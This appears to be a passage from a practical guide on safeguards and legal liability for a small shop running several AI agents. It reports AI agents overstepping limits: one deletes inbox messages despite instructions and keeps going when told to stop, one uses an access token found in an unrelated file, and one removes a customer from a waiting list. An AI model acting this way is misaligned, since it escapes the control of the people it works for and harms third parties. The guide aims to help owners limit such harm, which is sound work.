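Wiles and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent with a persona, Heath Ledger, and strict limits. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a recommendation to approve, reject or hold each payment. It can ask for missing documents, but it can't release money until a human manager signs off. The limits would work equally well if the firm called the agent "invoice matching", and that name might be less likely to suggest that someone in finance has already dealt with the problem.

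A short description of the task can therefore provide most of the benefits of a role label without giving the agent a human name or a place on the organization chart. No experiment has compared the two directly, so how much an owner would gain from using the description is uncertain. It is easy to try, though, and Wiles's results give little reason to expect that presenting the agent as a human employee would make staff keener to use AI.

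Kropp told Rogelberg that a firm which uses names and charts should be aware of how they change people's behaviour and manage the effects, but he does not advise firms to drop them altogether. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a named person who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions. They also want reviewers who request a second review to still check the work themselves.

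In a six-person shop, the named person will often be the owner, but an employee who deals with customers every day might be a better choice for the customer service agent. That employee would need permission to stop the agent and enough time to read its messages. Otherwise, putting their name on the chart would provide no more oversight than giving the agent a job title.

Someone also has to maintain the information that agents rely on. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary that shares its title with the Wiles paper, describes reviewers who check an AI answer only against its source. The answer may match the source even though the source is out of date. If the shop's price list still has last year's delivery charges, the customer service agent will quote them correctly and the owner, checking against the same list, will approve the wrong price. Each answer that passed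 this check would increase the owner's trust in the agent.

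## Which safeguards work without an expert on staff?

Small firms get the most from safeguards that keep working when nobody is watching. A limit on what an agent's account can do still holds when the owner is asleep or busy, but a weekly check of the books stops when the owner has no time for it. So it makes sense to set up the limits first, then add measures that take someone's time every week.

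Two official guides address much of this question. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026). The National AI Centre, an Australian government body, wrote *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) for organisations in the early stages of using AI.

### Permissions and separate accounts

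The owner gives each agent its own login to each service and switches off all access the job doesn't require. If an agent's account has no access to payments, the agent can't use it to pay a supplier, whatever its instructions say. Separate logins also let the owner see which agent did what and cut off one agent without locking out the others.

Written instructions are a much weaker limit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

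For the furniture shop, the permissions might look like this:

| Agent | May read | May prepare | May do alone | Only with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Task list, other agents' reports | Plans, daily summary | Assign tasks within an approved plan | Start a new plan, create an agent |
| Marketing | Catalogue, stock levels, past campaigns | Emails, adverts, price changes | Save drafts, correct product descriptions | Send a campaign, change a price, spend on adverts |
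| Customer service | Orders, customer messages, shop policies | Replies, refund requests | Send pre-written delivery updates | Send any other reply, promise a refund or replacement |
| Bookkeeping | Invoices, orders, bank statement | Payments, refunds, tax returns | Match invoices to orders, enter drafts in the ledger | Pay, refund, file a return, change a supplier's bank details |
| Purchasing | Stock levels, sales, supplier prices | Orders | Compare prices, update the reorder list | Place an order, add a supplier |

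The bookkeeping agent can prepare a payment but not release it. Many business bank accounts support this by letting one user set up a payment and requiring another to approve it.

Dynamic Business suggests that a person should sign off on anything hard to undo, including messages to customers. But if the agent wrote 60 delivery updates a day and each took 30 seconds to approve, that would use up half of the owner's hour. The shop usually only has to apologize for a wrong delivery date, so the owner might accept the risk of letting the agent send these updates without approval.

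Giving an agent its own login with limited permissions takes no programming, but the owner has to find the user settings in each service, and some services charge for extra logins. The owner can test the limits by logging in as the agent and trying something it shouldn't be able to do, such as issuing a $1 refund.

Permissions can still fail in several ways:

- **The settings are too coarse.** A service might let an account issue refunds or not, with no way to limit the amount.
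- **Access grows.** The joint guidance gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at launch. An attacker who gained control of a minor tool could then approve payments without triggering an alert. A reminder to review access every three months would help.
- **Keys are left lying around.** The PocketOS agent found its access token in an unrelated file, so the owner should remove passwords and keys from any folder an agent can read.
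- **The agent acts on someone else's system.** A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't reverse the removal. Limits on the user's own accounts would not necessarily have prevented this.

The shop can also introduce permissions gradually. In the first month, the agents might only read and prepare, while the owner carries out every action. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from an Australian state government, recommends starting with controlled testing.

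### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss even if every other check fails. The shop needs one cap on what it pays to run the agents and another on what the agents can spend on its behalf, because a cap on AI costs wouldn't stop an order for $8,000 of timber.

The simplest way to cap purchases is to give the purchasing agent its own bank account and card. If the owner tops the account up to $1,000 each week and allows no overdraft, the bank would decline an $8,000 payment. This takes ordinary banking skills and a few minutes a week.

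A per-purchase limit on the card does not cap total spending. With a $300 limit, an agent that placed ten orders a day could spend $3,000 a day. The limit also doesn't cover orders from suppliers that deliver first and invoice later, so the owner would have to ask those suppliers to confirm each order by phone. Refunds go through the payment company and need their own limit.

Limits on speed work in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. If the marketing agent could send only 30 emails an hour, an owner who noticed a wrong price within an hour would have to write to at most 30 customers instead of, say, 3,000. Whether a shop can set such a limit depends on the product it rents.

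### Backups that agents cannot reach

A backup is of little use if an agent can delete both it and the original. The shop should keep copies of its ledger, orders, customer list and catalogue in a separate account whose password no agent can access. It should also save each agent's instructions and memory so that the owner can restore a version that worked.

If agents take 200 actions a day, a firm that backs up nightly can lose at most one day's records, while one that backs up weekly could lose records of 1,000 actions in a five-day week. Most owners can export a file from their accounting software. An IT provider may need an afternoon to set up automatic copies.

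Backups often fail unnoticed, for example when a password expires and the copying stops. Every few months, someone should restore a copy and look for a recent order in it. Restoring a backup can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, and backups also preserve mistakes. If the bookkeeping agent has used the wrong tax code since March, every copy since then contains the error, and going back to February's copy would lose months of correct entries.

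The shop also needs a way to keep trading without its agents. The National AI Centre lists this among its "next steps", but a firm that relies on agents for orders and payments needs it from the first day. A printed list of suppliers and written steps for taking an order by hand would cover much of what the shop needs.

### Approval steps

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends everything else to a person. According to the joint guidance, the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

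Caps, backups and approval steps take little skill to switch on if the product has settings for them. The owner should check that the software itself stops an action that exceeds a cap or lacks approval. Approval steps need more attention than caps or backups because someone has to answer every request.

#### What the request shows

The wording of a request makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it, and the file name and recipient look fine.

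| What the request showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

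Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising the facts around consequences may have reduced wrong approvals further, but the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more.

At these speeds, the shop's owner would need about 11 minutes a day to answer 20 requests in the best format, and just over 5 with the short descriptions. The extra six minutes seem well worth it. The owner could look for a product that writes requests like "Refund $400 on order 1182. The customer is owed $40." Even with the best format, though, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, so approval steps can't replace narrow permissions.

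Software that blocked actions did better in a separate test without participants. A monitor tracked where each file's contents had come from and stopped any action that broke the restriction or that it couldn't verify. For one agent, the share of forbidden actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A small firm couldn't build such a monitor and would have to get one from a vendor.

#### Rules set in advance

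Yan tested whether standing rules save time by having some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. These participants blocked about 40% of the assistant's unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve every action. They answered fewer requests but did not reliably spend less time overall, counting the time they took to set the rules.

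The main reason seems to be that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. Participants themselves had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The shop's owner would do better to write "never" wherever an agent has no reason to act. For example, the marketing agent never needs to change a supplier's bank details, so the rule for that action can be "never" instead of "ask".

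The timing of requests also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at points along the way cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The shop's owner could approve the supplier and the quantity before the purchasing agent arranges delivery. The time saving doesn't show that people caught more errors.

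### Sample checks and planted errors

Sample checks take time every week, and an owner who finds few errors can't tell whether the agents made few or the checking was poor. Planting known errors in the work helps the owner find out which. Software testers use the same method, called error seeding.

Suppose the shop's owner reviews 20 irreversible actions a day before they go ahead. Over ten five-day weeks that is 1,000 actions, of which about 20 would be real errors at a 2% error rate. Each week, an employee adds two false requests to the owner's list, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. The employee keeps a record of them and, if the owner approves one, cancels it before money moves.

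After ten weeks, the owner has found 9 of the 20 planted errors, which gives a detection rate of

9 / 20 = 45%

In the same ten weeks, the owner also found 9 real errors. If those are 45% of the total, the number present was about

9 / 0.45 = 20

so about 11 real errors got through. At $2,000 each, they would have cost the shop $22,000.

The calculation works only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the employee plants obvious mistakes, such as a payment with an extra zero, while the real errors are wrong tax codes, the result will overstate the share of errors the owner catches. If the owner finds only 30% of the real errors, then 30 were present and 21 got through. Planting copies of past mistakes that the accountant corrected would make the test more realistic.

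Twenty planted errors also give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. That would mean between about 14 and 35 real errors. The test probably overstates how well the owner usually checks, because the owner knows about the test and errors are twice as common as normal.

Planting errors in the agents' work gives a rough measure of how well an owner catches mistakes. An owner who finds eight of ten planted errors in customer emails but one of ten in the ledger has good reason to pay someone else to check the ledger. The test requires no technical skill, but someone else has to plant the errors, because owners would recognise their own.

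### Help from outside

**An accountant** can catch errors that the owner doesn't know how to recognise. By checking 30 ledger entries of their choice each month, the accountant would find a repeated wrong tax code much sooner than in a yearly review. The accountant needs to see the original invoices, since an entry can look correct and still not match its invoice. The monthly check costs money and comes too late to stop a payment.

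**An IT provider** can set up the separate accounts, automate the backups and test a restore. Most of this is one-off work that doesn't require AI expertise. The provider may also get broad access to the shop's systems, so the owner needs to know who holds which passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) directs small businesses to a list of questions to ask such providers.

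The vendor knows the product best but has an interest in making it look safe. The National AI Centre advises buyers to ask for proof of proper testing. An owner without training may struggle to judge a technical report, so a demonstration may be more useful. For example, the vendor could show an agent trying to exceed its refund limit and where the attempt appears in the log.

Some public help is free. *SMEC AI launches national line to aid SME AI adoption* (Tarre, 2026) describes a phone line for small and medium-sized Australian firms. The government-backed centres described in *AI Adopt Centres* offer one-to-one consultations, but only to eligible firms in priority sectors such as medical science and agriculture.

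### Do added rules improve agents' work?

In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues at IBM tested rules that software applies at set points while an agent works. The rules blocked certain requests, supplied step-by-step procedures and added warnings about particular tools. The researchers used 27 customer service tasks from health insurance and 26 back-office tasks. Across three models, the share of tasks completed correctly rose by 15 to 37.7 percentage points. In another test with one model, success on the back-office tasks rose from 46.2% with no rules to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five.

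These gains are large, but they would probably be smaller on unfamiliar work, because some of the rules dealt with specific problems in the test tasks, such as a data source known to be unreliable. The tests also measured how often the agent completed a task, not how much harm the rules prevented. Shlomov and colleagues demonstrated an approval step that paused the agent before it deleted a database, but they didn't measure its effect separately.

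Rules that exist only as text have a more mixed record. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested the effect of adding a procedure of about 5,200 characters to agents' instructions for administrative tasks in healthcare. With Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate on requests for insurers' approval of treatment rose from 24% to 40%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same procedure lowered the average score on another kind of task by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

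Shorter and more specific instructions did better in some of these tests. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6, one sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved raised successes from 2 to 4 out of 20, while the full procedure led to 1. Such small differences could be due to chance. The result was clearer with Opus 4.8. It succeeded on 17 of 25 approval requests when given a description of what a finished case required, based on that case's policy and published standards, compared with 10 when given the general procedure.

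The shop could easily copy this by defining a refund as finished when the amount matches the order, the payment company's website shows the refund, and the customer has a confirmation. Those three conditions would probably help the agent more than a page of advice about being careful.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real but very small shop in the company's office. The shop's agent had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times, so Anthropic instructed it to research both before answering. Prices and waiting times went up but became more realistic, and Anthropic counts the instruction among its most effective changes. The agent still could not pay for stock without going through a person.

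Adding a "CEO" agent to control the shopkeeper helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the CEO agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the two agents missed the same problems because they ran on the same model. Anthropic also upgraded the models and tools during the experiment, so the effect of any single change is uncertain.

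Experiments support more informative approval requests, rules enforced by software and short, specific instructions, though none took place in an ordinary small firm. The case for separate accounts, spending caps and outside backups comes from official advice and past accidents. They are still worth adopting now, because a bank can block a payment even when the owner isn't paying attention. Nobody seems to have measured how often small firms set up these three safeguards correctly and keep them in place. Evidence that outside help reduces agents' errors is also hard to find.

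### How much of the official guidance can a small firm follow?

The joint guidance is written for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and much of it requires engineers. The National AI Centre's guide is easier to use, with 13 actions for getting started and 17 next steps.

| Recommendation | Source | Can a five-person firm do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person in charge, write an AI policy and list every AI system | National AI Centre | Yes, in an afternoon |
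| Give people a way to challenge an AI decision | National AI Centre | Yes, with a phone number that a person answers |
| Test before use and monitor afterwards | Both | Partly, with trial orders and sample checks |
| Limit each agent to the access its task needs | Australian Signals Directorate | Yes, if each service has suitable settings |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Yes, if the product can enforce it |
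| Prevent agents from changing the logs | Australian Signals Directorate | Only if the vendor has built this in |
| Monitor all agent operations, including internal processes | Australian Signals Directorate | No |
| Simulate attacks on the agents | Australian Signals Directorate | No, except by paying a specialist |
| Use cryptographic proof of each agent's identity | Australian Signals Directorate | No, this is the vendor's job |

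The National AI Centre publishes templates for the policy and the list of AI systems. The named person can be the owner, according to Dynamic Business. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence for small business* includes a security checklist for small firms.

The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is the hardest recommendation for the shop to accept. Paying suppliers and handling customers' personal details would probably fall outside that limit, so an owner who followed the advice strictly would keep the marketing agent's drafts and the purchasing agent's price comparisons but do most of the bookkeeping without an agent. The permission table above is less strict because it lets agents prepare sensitive work, but this still exposes the shop to data leaks and to errors that the owner approves by mistake.

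### When supervision costs more than it saves

An agent saves time only if checking, correcting and maintaining its work takes less time than doing the job another way. Suppose the shop receives 60 supplier invoices a week and an employee can enter each one in three minutes.

| Method | Weekly work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 invoices at 3 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Agent, with every entry checked | 120 minutes of checking, 12 of corrections, 60 of upkeep | 192 minutes |
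| Agent, with 10 entries checked | 20 minutes of checking, 60 of upkeep | 80 minutes |
| Fixed rule that enters invoices matching an order exactly | 20 unmatched invoices by hand, 15 minutes of upkeep | 75 minutes |

If the owner checks everything, using the agent takes longer than doing the work by hand. Checking only ten entries saves 100 minutes, but at a detection rate of 45% the owner would catch fewer than one error in ten. The fixed rule is slightly faster and can't invent an amount, although it will copy a supplier's mistake if the order contains the same one. The six agencies likewise advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value work.

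How much time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check compared with doing the work by hand. If a sale email takes an hour to write and five minutes to check, the marketing agent could save the shop time even if the owner reads every word. For a refund, looking up the order and working out the amount may be most of the job, and the owner would have to repeat both steps to check the agent's work, so the agent would save little time.

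## Who answers when a small firm's agents do harm?

An AI agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so any loss it causes falls on a person or a company. When a small firm's agent misleads a customer, the firm usually has to pay first. Its contracts with the vendor and the insurer mostly determine whether the firm can pass on any of the cost.

### One mistaken promise

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's customer service agent whether she can return a made-to-measure table. The shop doesn't take such tables back, but the agent promises a full refund if she returns it within 90 days. She orders the table for $900 and returns it two months later. The shop can resell it for only $200, so keeping the promise costs the shop $700.

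| Who might bear the $700 | Why | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The agent dealt with the customer on its behalf | The customer can't show that she relied on the promise |
| The owner | A sole trader is personally liable for the business's debts | Trading as a limited company, which generally keeps its debts separate |
| The vendor | The shop claims that the agent was faulty | Terms that disclaim accuracy or cap what the vendor pays |
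| The insurer | The shop's policy covers mistakes that cost customers money | An excess (the part of a claim the shop pays itself) above $700, or an exclusion for AI |

The customer will probably complain to the shop, since she bought the table there and may never have heard of the vendor. Giving the agent a job title doesn't mean it can be made to pay, even if the title makes some managers feel less responsible.

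### What courts have decided

The closest decided cases concern chatbots that gave wrong answers, not teams of agents that took actions. An early one is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

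Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal agreed on every point and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

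The shop's customer would have a similar claim, because she asked before ordering and could say she wouldn't otherwise have bought the table. This kind of claim would be much weaker if she had asked only after delivery, because she would already have spent the money.

Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling does not settle whether clear terms could protect a firm. Business Law Today adds that the tribunal is not a court, which limits the ruling's weight elsewhere.

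**Germany** has a closer case from 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a cosmetic clinic's chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. As the law firm HÄRTING explains, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

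The company had already reworked the chatbot and called the statements a regrettable technical slip. But it hadn't signed the undertaking that Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had demanded, and the association then sued. A firm can therefore be sued even after it has fixed the agent, and even if no customer has lost money. In June the judgment was not yet final, and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

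On 28 May, the Munich regional court reached a similar result about Google's AI-written search summaries, treating them as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. A notice under the shop's chat window that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore protect the shop less than its owner expects. But Google both built and ran its system, so the case doesn't show how a court would divide a loss between a vendor and a deployer.

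In **China**, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against a chatbot's developer in January 2026. The chatbot had invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to City News Service, the court said AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so can't make a binding offer. The user had also shown no concrete harm, and nobody had authorised the AI to make such promises, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

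This probably offers the furniture shop little protection. The defendant had built a general chatbot, whereas the shop uses its agent specifically to answer questions about orders and refunds. A court could well see that as authorisation.

Other disputes may never produce a ruling. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a car dealer withdrew a buy-back offer its chatbot had made. Many customers would probably drop a dispute over a few hundred dollars.

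### American law

In American law, an "agent" is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by a promise it never approved if the principal's own conduct led a reasonable customer to think the agent had the power to make that promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a chat window with the company's branding and an official customer service role could have the same effect.

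The customer's belief has to be reasonable, so someone who talks the shop's agent into selling a $900 table for $1 would have a weak case, though that doesn't help the shop much once the table is gone. *Regulating AI Agents* reports similar losses. *Project Vend*'s shopkeeping agent also ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

General consumer protection law also bars businesses from deceiving customers, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the claim. If the marketing agent invents a former price of $1,400 to make $900 look like a bargain, the shop has advertised a false discount.

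States are adding their own rules. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

From 1 January 2027, Californians will also have a right to speak to a human customer service agent. Businesses must try to connect them within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) gives the limit for a scheduled call as one business day. A shop whose owner is often out delivering furniture would probably depend on scheduled calls. An owner with Californian customers would need to check whether the law covers a business that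 small.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a small deployer

The AI Act sets duties for firms and fines for breaking them, but it doesn't determine who compensates a harmed customer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026.

**AI literacy.** Article 4 already applies to any firm whose staff use AI at work, even for low-risk tasks. It used to require firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the amendments, says the stricter duty was a burden on smaller firms in particular. The furniture shop could sensibly start with a short session on what each agent may do, how it tends to fail and how to stop it.

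The July amendments postponed the AI Act's rules on human oversight in Articles 14 and 26 but didn't rewrite them. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which decides which safeguards to build in and which to leave to the deployer. The provider also has to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a warning in the manual won't help much if the owner of a small firm approves agents' requests while doing other work.

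Article 26 requires deployers to assign a competent overseer, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must tell workers before using the system on them, and tell other people when it helps make decisions about them. If the system seems to present a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's text of the article contains no exemption for small firms.

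IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms often point to an organisation chart as if that were enough to prove human oversight.

#### Which uses count as high-risk

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, which include hiring and managing staff but not selling furniture. The table applies examples from the European Commission's *Employment* page to the shop. It also includes credit assessment, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists as a high-risk use.

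| What the shop's agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants by their CVs | Yes |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advert | Yes |
| Gives the best shifts to staff with the best punctuality and customer ratings | Yes |
| Decides whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments | Yes |
| Finds a time for a job interview and sends reminders | No, because this is a narrow procedural task |
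| Tracks parcels and reports labelling mistakes to an employee | No |
| Answers customers, orders timber or records refunds | No, in ordinary use |

A use stays on the high-risk list even if a person approves each decision. According to datenrecht.ch, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them as low-risk.

Under Article 25, a firm that puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use can become its provider, with the much heavier duties of a company that builds one. An owner could do this by accident, for example by telling the shop's general-purpose customer service agent to rank 40 applicants for a driver's job. The original vendor normally has to help by supplying documentation and describing known failures. But this doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product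 into a high-risk system, so the shop could have to meet its new duties without the vendor's help.

These rules start in December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but vendors update agents so often that the exemption may not last long.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that lawmakers did not postpone the duty of providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The vendor has this duty for a rented agent, but a shop that builds its own agent may have to inform people itself.

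#### Relief for small firms

Small firms that build high-risk systems get simplified technical paperwork and lighter quality management requirements. A small firm that only uses agents gains less, though it benefits from the softer AI literacy duty and the practical examples that the Commission must publish. National authorities must also consider a small firm's economic viability when they set penalties, and the Act caps a small firm's fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

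### Vendor terms and insurance

Business software contracts typically leave most of the risk with the customer. The vendor commonly provides the product "as is", makes the customer responsible for checking its output, excludes liability for lost profits and caps its own liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

If the shop pays $50 a month, a cap of that kind would be $600. Even if the vendor accepted full blame for the mistaken promise, the shop would still lose $100. Agents can also repeat a mistake. If 20 customers received the same promise and returned their tables, the shop would lose $14,000 and could recover at most $600.

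Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms. Australia's law against unfair standard contract terms, for example, also protects small businesses. But a lawyer could easily cost more than the $700 at stake.

**Insurance** may not cover the loss. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so they usually wouldn't cover a mistaken refund promise. Professional indemnity insurance fits better because it covers financial harm from a firm's mistakes, but a furniture shop may not have it. Even if it does, a policy with a $1,000 excess would pay nothing towards a single $700 loss. Cyber insurance often requires an attack or a data breach, and this example involves neither.

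Insurers are also starting to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional standard clauses, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, so that general liability policies don't cover harm arising from generative AI. It is unclear how many small firms' policies now include them. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers among those leaving businesses to pay for chatbots' invented answers. An owner could ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers costly mistakes that an agent makes without being attacked.

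### Should vendors carry more of the loss?

Those who would hold deployers responsible argue that deployers control the agent. The shop chose the agent, connected it to customers and decided whether it could send replies without approval. Heaton relays the view of Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. A company would be liable for mistakes by writers it employed, and on their view it shouldn't be able to "hide behind the excuse of faulty AI". If it could, it would save money by replacing careful staff with error-prone software, and its customers would be harmed by the mistakes.

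Firms that deploy agents also can't easily claim to be surprised when one does harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published accidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable. An owner needn't have predicted the exact mistake, because agents are known to be unpredictable. The paper adds that a responsible director couldn't deploy such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

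One argument for shifting some of the loss to vendors is that a small firm like the shop can't inspect the model or test the agent in thousands of conversations. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the existing information gap between the companies that build AI and those that use it. It also describes a "many hands" problem, in which so many companies contribute to an agent that responsibility becomes fragmented.

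Vendors can also often prevent errors more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 small customers could spend $50,000 on a default setting that stops its agents from promising refunds outside a shop's written policy. If each customer instead spent an hour, worth $40, setting up the same protection, the total would be $400,000. In practice, many would never do it. The PocketOS dispute was partly about such a default, since only Railway could add a delay to its own deletion command.

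However, the vendor can't prevent every error. If the owner never gave the agent the returns policy, or wrote one that contradicted itself, a better default might not have helped. Vendors that had to pay for such mistakes would probably raise prices or stop serving small firms. The Hangzhou court worried that strict liability (liability without fault) could hinder innovation. Blycha and colleagues think it could also deter deployers who had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a legal registry of agents as part of the answer, so they have a reason to stress the flaws in existing law.

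Vendors can already face legal claims in some cases. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American court in 2024 let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI hiring software had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not find the vendor liable. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The outcome may clarify what the law requires of developers, though the case concerns alleged cyberattacks, not refunds.

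The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation from the manufacturer for injury, damaged property or lost data, but a shop could not use it to recover the cost of a refund.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since who should pay the customer is separate from who should bear the final cost. The shop should pay the customer, who had no way of knowing which company caused the mistake. But the shop shouldn't necessarily bear the final cost when the vendor could have prevented the error and the shop couldn't. Letting vendors cap their liability at a few hundred dollars in those cases gives them little reason to improve their default settings.

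To recover anything, the shop would still have to prove what went wrong. If the agent had the correct policy and didn't follow it, the evidence is in a log that the vendor may control and the owner may be unable to read. Requiring vendors to hand over a readable log after an incident could help small firms more than raising the cap on vendors' liability, because small firms can't afford to go to court for the larger sum.
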